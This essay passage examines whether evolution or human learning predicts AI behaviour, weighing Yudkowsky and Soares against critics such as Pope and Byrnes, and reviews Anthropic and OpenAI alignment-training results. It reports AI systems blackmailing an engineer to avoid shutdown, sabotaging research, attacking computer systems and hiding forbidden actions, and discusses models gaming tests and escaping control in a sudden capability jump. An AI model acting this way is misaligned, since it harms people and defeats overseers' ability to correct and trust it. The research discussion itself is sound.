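At the implementational level, two learners count as the same if they learn using similar physical parts. Brains and the computers that run neural networks clearly differ here. Neurons communicate mostly by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, and synapses change through chemistry and growth. Computer chips store weights as numbers and multiply large tables of them.

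Many such differences need not affect what a system learns. A network trained on two makes of chip should learn much the same thing, apart from the effects of rounding. The differences that matter limit which algorithm can run. A synapse has access only to nearby signals, which is the main obstacle to exact backpropagation in the brain. A computer can also store many examples and average their gradients before changing any weights, while an animal has to learn from experiences as they come. When Song and colleagues trained image classifiers on one example at a time, prospective configuration reached a lower error than backpropagation. But letting the network settle takes a lot of computation on digital chips, although analogue hardware might do it much faster. So developers may prefer backpropagation partly because it suits the hardware they have.

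Synapses also change in ways that backpropagation doesn't include. *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (2025) lists several that a theory of learning in the brain has to accommodate. Activity at one synapse can alter others that took no part in the signal, and how easily a synapse changes depends on its history. The second property is a little like Adam's step sizes, which also depend on the past. Whether we call this property a fact about the hardware or about the algorithm is partly a matter of choice, and Ku and colleagues point out that neural networks in general blur that distinction.

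### Language models and human language

Researchers use the same three levels in a current debate about whether we can learn anything about people from language models. Ku and colleagues recommend different tools for each level: the training objective for the functional level, patterns of error for the algorithmic level, and changes to a network's activations for the implementational level. In one of their examples, models that process both images and text had to describe several objects at once. The models sometimes combined features of different objects, reporting a red circle when the picture showed a red square and a blue circle. People make similar mistakes in tests of visual memory. Ku and colleagues infer that people and the models both process several items in parallel and represent them with shared features.

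Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared successes that two systems use the same algorithm, because the task determines the right answer but allows many wrong ones. The evidence is still indirect, since different algorithms can make the same mistakes.

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that linguists should take language models seriously, and the journal published replies from other researchers. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) answers those replies. Two replies, one by Resnik and one by Nair and Phillips, used Marr's levels to object that matching people's behaviour doesn't show that a model uses the same algorithm as people. Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything humans have written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. He also notes that sharks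 find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation.

Whether to expect a match depends partly on the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so systems that succeed at hard tasks should be alike. Resnik doubts that this applies to language, because language breaks down into distinct problems that can be solved separately. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people seem to process sounds, grammar and meaning together, which would make language one hard problem, more like vision. They also cite similarities between transformers and models of human working memory, but they accept that convergence may not happen and that flexible methods for interpreting networks can find structure that isn't there.

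They answer the shark example by saying that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from sharks whose brains were easy to examine, whether or not the mechanisms matched. The scientists could find out what catching prey requires and which of their assumptions were wrong. This is a good defence of studying language models, but it works even if the algorithms are completely different, so in making it they concede Resnik's main point.

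Most of that exchange is about how a finished system processes language, and two systems could process language the same way without having learned it the same way. Several replies object that language models are trained on far more words than a child hears and master language along a different path. Futrell and Mahowald regard these as questions for research, and claim only that the models show language can be learned without built-in rules specific to language. They cite a 2024 study that they both co-authored, in which models learned English more easily than any of the artificially distorted versions of it. The models therefore have some bias that suits real languages. Finding out whether children have the same bias requires evidence about children, such as the mistakes they make and the order in which they stop making them.

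## Which level matters when evolution or human learning is used to predict AI?

People who predict AI behaviour from evolution or human learning apply a finding about one system to another, usually without saying which mechanisms may differ. In the best-known example, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception, so training may produce an AI that wants things its developers don't intend.

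### What the argument assumes

A critical post, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. Evolution is like a loss function on which developers train a model.
2. Humans don't want to minimise that loss.
3. So AIs won't want to minimise the loss on which developers train them.

The post's author objects that evolution has no goals, but accepts that we can imagine one for the sake of argument. The mismatch between that goal and what people want depends on which goal we imagine. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist compares natural selection to cattle breeding. We say farmers breed cows for milk, not for "fitness". By the same standard, selection favoured people who could mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. People still want sex, food, friends and health, so the mismatch looks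 much smaller than if the goal is to spread one's genes.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that natural selection and gradient descent both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". This is close to a functional description, because it includes the adjustments and their result but not what the parameters are or how they produce behaviour.

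A similarity at this level is enough for a counterexample. The pessimist in the dialogue uses evolution to refute the idea that a system trained on a reward will always pursue that reward. One case is enough to do that, just as Putnam needed only one mental state with different physical correlates in two species. But the optimist never believed the idea, and replies that the result depends on what developers train for and how. A single case isn't enough to work out how often training fails, or in what way.

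Yudkowsky and Soares themselves grant that human evolution and AI training differ greatly. Language models learn from human text and artificial tasks, while our ancestors had to cooperate, compete and find mates in bands of hunter-gatherers. The results of natural selection also had to fit into about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, and selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a model directly, after each batch of text. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much as the genome.

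They don't find these differences reassuring. Genes couldn't hold a complete guide to when lying is advantageous, so making people really care about honesty was a simple way to make them seem honest. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so this shortcut is less necessary. They argue that a model can learn to predict what a loyal friend would say without becoming one, just as it can predict what a drunk person would say without getting drunk.

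### Two causal chains

Critics of the analogy start from the same difference between genome and parameters, but they draw a more hopeful conclusion from it. The two chains are:

- **Evolution:** reproductive success → genome → learning rules and built-in rewards → learning from experience → what a person thinks and wants
- **Gradient descent:** loss or reward → parameters → what a model computes and does

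Natural selection affects thoughts only indirectly, by changing a genome that builds a learner, which then learns. Gradient descent directly changes the parameters a model computes with. On this view, human learning is a closer match to gradient descent than evolution is, because it also directly changes the system that does the thinking.

Byrnes suggests different pairs in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks). The genome corresponds to the code that engineers write to train a model, a lifetime of learning to the training, an adult to the trained model, and evolution to the engineers.

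Byrnes mainly argues about how people will build AGI. When he wrote, every well-known learning algorithm had been designed by people, and he expects the same of AGI. Automated search suits programs that are quick to run but far too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. It suits learning algorithms poorly, because they rest on fairly simple principles but may take weeks to run. Byrnes has no idea whether AGI designed by people would be safer than AGI found by a blind search.

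The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that contraception isn't a case of a trained system misbehaving in a new situation. People alive today learned what to want during their own lives, in the modern world, not on the ancient savannah. Comparing ancient and modern people therefore means comparing two training runs on different data, while the worry about AI concerns a single trained model that meets something new.

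If the first chain is right, once we know how someone's brain learns, what it finds rewarding and what the person has experienced, we learn nothing more about what they want from knowing how evolution produced that brain. But evolution's mismatch is still relevant to AI. Part of it arose when selection built rewards for sex and sweet food instead of for descendants. Developers who write a reward function have a similar problem, because they must choose something measurable to stand in for what they want. Unlike selection, they can think about the choice and change it.

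Both sides can also be right about adjusting parameters directly. It gives developers finer control over whatever they can score, and it gives training more ways to achieve a good score. We can't tell from the chains which effect is larger.

### Two more ways to pair the systems

*Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* (Buckman) pairs gradient descent with evolution and in-context learning with human learning. Evolution and training are both slow, use enormous amounts of experience and can wipe out old abilities. People and trained models can both pick up a new skill from an explanation or a few examples. Buckman also gives a counterexample to his pairing. Language models have more parameters than human DNA could hold, and at the start of a conversation they can do far more than a newborn baby.

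His pairing is useful for questions about speed and amounts of data. It is less useful for questions about goals, because a trained model already has strong tendencies before anyone types a prompt, while people acquire many of their values as they grow up.

Another proposal is that training resembles selective breeding. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as developers choose the rewards and the training data. Nobody makes such choices in natural selection, and in human learning nobody chooses what a child's brain finds rewarding. Dogs are an encouraging example because people bred them to get along with people, and they mostly do.

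Breeding can also go wrong, as the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* points out. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects evolved to eat larvae rather than to breed less. When others selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. The optimist replies that these breeders hadn't thought carefully about what they were selecting for. Breeding still works through a genome, so it shares the long causal chain of natural selection.

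| Gradient descent compared with | What matches | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Many small adjustments that improve a score | The genome stands between the score and the mind |
| Human learning | Learning directly changes what does the thinking | Nobody designs the brain's rewards |
| Evolution, with in-context learning as human learning | A slow phase followed by a fast one | Models start with much more knowledge than babies |
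| Selective breeding | Someone chooses what to reward, and in what conditions | The genome stands between the score and the mind |

The mathematical links between natural selection and gradient descent, such as the Price equation, describe how genes or parameters change in response to a score. Defenders of the comparison can cite these links, but they cover only the first step in each chain, not what the genes or parameters then do.

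A short stretch of DNA can change how a brain develops and so affect long sequences of thought. But Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama's 126 layers allow only about 500 consecutive steps per token, though a model can go further by writing out its reasoning. A solution that is simple for evolution may therefore be hard for AI training to reach, or the reverse, even if both follow their gradients in the same way.

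It therefore helps to separate the outer algorithm (selection or gradient descent), the inner algorithm it produces (a brain or a trained network) and their combined effects. We can describe each at any of Marr's levels. In the argument from evolution, we predict effects in AI from effects in humans because the outer algorithms are functionally alike. Whether this similarity is enough depends on which effect we want to predict.

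### Goals that differ from the training target

Suppose a learner gets a reward whenever it picks the more nutritious of two foods, and in all 1,000 training choices the more nutritious food is also the sweeter one. A learner that wants nutrition and one that wants sweetness both score 100 per cent, so a training method that uses only the score cannot distinguish them. If the sweeter food is less nutritious in 50 of the choices, the learner that wants sweetness scores 95 per cent, and training can favour the one that wants nutrition.

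This problem can arise in natural selection, in a child's learning or in gradient descent, so it doesn't depend on having a genome. It is the best reason to think that a functional similarity supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. When the problem arises, what the learner ends up wanting depends on several other variables.

| | Evolution | Human learning | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Reproduction | The brain's own rewards | What developers intend |
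| Did training separate the target from things that usually go with it? | Seldom | Seldom | As far as the data and scoring allow |
| Could the learner have a concept of the target? | No, since nobody knew about genes | Hardly, in childhood | Usually, if texts describe it |
| Does the score act directly on what does the thinking? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does correction continue in new situations? | Only over generations | Yes | Only if developers keep training |

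Selection couldn't favour people who valued the spread of their genes as such, because none of our ancestors had that concept. A language model can explain what its developers want, so training could in principle make that its goal. This is an important difference from evolution, but understanding a goal isn't the same as having it, as Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the drunk person shows.

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks the second row of the table also favours gradient descent. Evolution selected genes only by how well they spread, but developers can give a model billions of examples of what they want, which makes surprising solutions much less likely. The pessimist answers that a trained assistant seems helpful because training selected it for seeming helpful. More examples don't help if the people scoring them can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good. In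 the food example, this would be like adding a million more choices in which the sweeter food is also more nutritious.

Evolution is good evidence that a mismatch can occur, but poor evidence about how likely one is in AI. The comparison would become stronger if models learned to recognise tests and behaved well only during them, because test scores could no longer distinguish a model with the intended goal from one whose goal is to pass. It would become weaker if researchers could inspect a network and reliably identify its goal.

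Developers have already found some mismatches without using the analogy. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. It also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This makes it harder to catch a mismatch by reading what a model writes.

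### A sudden jump in ability

Humans gained enormous power very quickly by evolutionary standards. Some people expect a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which abilities suddenly grow across many fields and the methods that kept the system under control stop working.

Pope attributes the human jump to culture, which let people pass on some of what they learned. In most species, almost all of an animal's learning disappears when it dies. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per evolutionary step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes. These figures are rough and treat a brain update and an evolutionary step as equally informative, but the gap is so wide that the exact numbers hardly matter.

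On this account, the jump had three causes: a fast learner inside a slow process, the repeated loss of nearly everything it learned, and later a way to keep some of it.

| | Evolution | Human learning | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a much faster learner inside a slow process? | Yes, the brain | Not within one life | Not in ordinary training |
| Does the system lose most of what it learns? | Yes, at each death | No, though people forget | No, the parameters keep it |
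| Could a new way of keeping it cause a jump? | Yes, culture did | Only across generations | Only if a lot is being lost |

Developers train most new models from scratch, so some learning is lost between one model and the next. But each leading model has used several times more computing power than the last, so Pope thinks even perfect reuse of that learning would help much less than culture helped humans. He also argues that developers have no reason to copy evolution's wasteful arrangement. In 2023 he doubted that OpenAI had used as much computing power in total to tune GPT-4's design as it used for the final training run.

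The table changes if we use Buckman's pairing, in which gradient descent is the slow process and in-context learning the fast one. A model normally loses what it has worked out in a conversation when the conversation ends. A reader of Pope's post asked whether very long chains of reasoning now recreate the conditions behind the human jump. Another reader replied that developers can train a model on its reasoning, whereas an animal's experiences aren't written into its offspring's genes. AI therefore already has a way to pass on what it learns, as humans do through culture. The prediction would become more plausible if models came to learn far more in use than in training, lost most of it, and then gained a way to keep it.

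Another explanation of the human jump is that selection began to favour the abilities behind technology only late in our history. Even if that is right, it gives little reason to expect a similar jump in AI, because developers select for useful abilities from the beginning.

None of this rules out a sudden jump from some other cause. Pope suggests that AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. There are signs of the first. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed ways to train misbehaviour out of a model. The best of their methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. This was a narrow task with a clear score, so the result doesn't show how quickly AI research as a whole will speed up, but it is much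 more relevant to that question than the speed of human evolution is.

### Values acquired through reward

People who prefer the comparison with human learning often use it to predict that developers who reward kind and honest behaviour will get kind and honest models. We like ice cream because we have eaten it and found it rewarding, and someone who grew up with a much-loved dog usually goes on caring about dogs. They expect models to acquire values in the same way.

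Whether this works depends on at least four variables:

- **What sets the reward.** Selection built the reward circuits in human brains, and the people who raise a child can only work with them. Developers choose a model's rewards, although they often train a second model to imitate human judgements and let it do the scoring.
- **What the learner was doing when the reward came.** In both people and models, a reward strengthens whatever led to it, which may not be what the teacher had in mind. A child praised for a tidy room may learn to push everything under the bed.
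- **What the learner was like beforehand.** A language model has read about heroes, criminals and dangerous robots before it gets its first reward. Newborn babies have read nothing, but they have inherited tendencies that a model lacks.
- **How the learner changes.** As the experiments on dopamine and prospective configuration suggest, brains may not assign credit in the way backpropagation does, so the same reward could strengthen different things.

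Natural selection doesn't match on any of these variables except perhaps the first, because it didn't reward anyone during their lifetime. It only shaped the circuits that produce rewards. Human learning matches best on the second variable, but the match is too incomplete to conclude that a model will come to value what developers reward. Pope himself says only that human learning is more informative than evolution, which he considers a very low bar.

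Human learning isn't wholly reassuring. An engineer who designed the human brain 100,000 years ago, and wanted people to have many descendants, might sensibly have made sweet food rewarding, injuries painful and exploration enjoyable. She would probably not have expected people to invent soft drinks, explore imaginary worlds in video games or take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. All of these result from people learning through the rewards she chose, in a world they had changed. An AI that could invent new technology might surprise its developers in the same way.

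People also don't simply want reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved. A parent would count this as a success, because the child has come to care about the people who provided the rewards, but someone who had designed the brain to maximise reward would count it as a failure. As with evolution, whether human learning succeeded depends on which target we compare it with.

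The prediction would be better supported if models rewarded for good behaviour in one kind of situation reliably behaved well in very different ones. Researchers can test this without referring to people.

### Evidence from trained models

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues ran such tests at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and reported them in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). An earlier version of Claude had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it then chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

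| Extra training | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing in similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising people on ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The model responded correctly in all of the refusal examples, but those with better explanations worked much better. The advice examples were the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model didn't have to act. Yet they achieved the same result with about 1/28 of the text, and the model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader audit. Misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how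 Claude should behave.

Neither analogy would have predicted these numbers. The functional description "reward the model for refusing" fits both the examples that worked and those that mostly didn't. The results depended on the content of the examples and on what the model had already learned about how AI characters behave. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model was reverting to the way AIs behave in science fiction. In another experiment, blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent after they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them aimed at the test.

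But Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes, because some of Kutasov and colleagues' own training also generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training.

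The findings on training on documents are harder to reconcile. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that its benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear once a model had learned to reason. It also reports little difference between training on documents about aligned and misaligned AI in more realistic chats and tasks. The two companies used different models and documents, and Anthropic's later training was aimed at harmless behaviour. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and changing one at a time could show which does.

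Experiments like these make the analogies less necessary. Pope argues that if we understand what caused something in human evolution, and that cause is missing from AI development, we shouldn't cite evolution at all when forecasting AI. That seems right for any question researchers can test directly. But this condition is hard to meet because it requires knowing the cause, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their own methods worked.

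Results from today's models still have to carry over to later ones. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. A selection diagram comparing current and future models could leave the basic training method unmarked if developers keep using gradient descent, but it would need marks on the training data, the rewards, and the model's ability to recognise a test or hide what it is doing. A comparison with evolution needs more marks than this, but these few may be on the variables that matter most.

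Researchers can at least check such predictions as they go by using one model to predict the next. Chen and colleagues tested fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, and found that the best fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They chose kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests measure, so the result doesn't cover a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour during testing.

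Human evolution is still the only known case in which an optimiser produced general intelligence, so it can suggest what to look for in AI far more capable than any researchers can examine. For example, an experimenter could train models on a goal and a substitute that always agree, then separate the two and see which one the models pursue as they become more capable. The result would be better evidence about AI than human evolution is.
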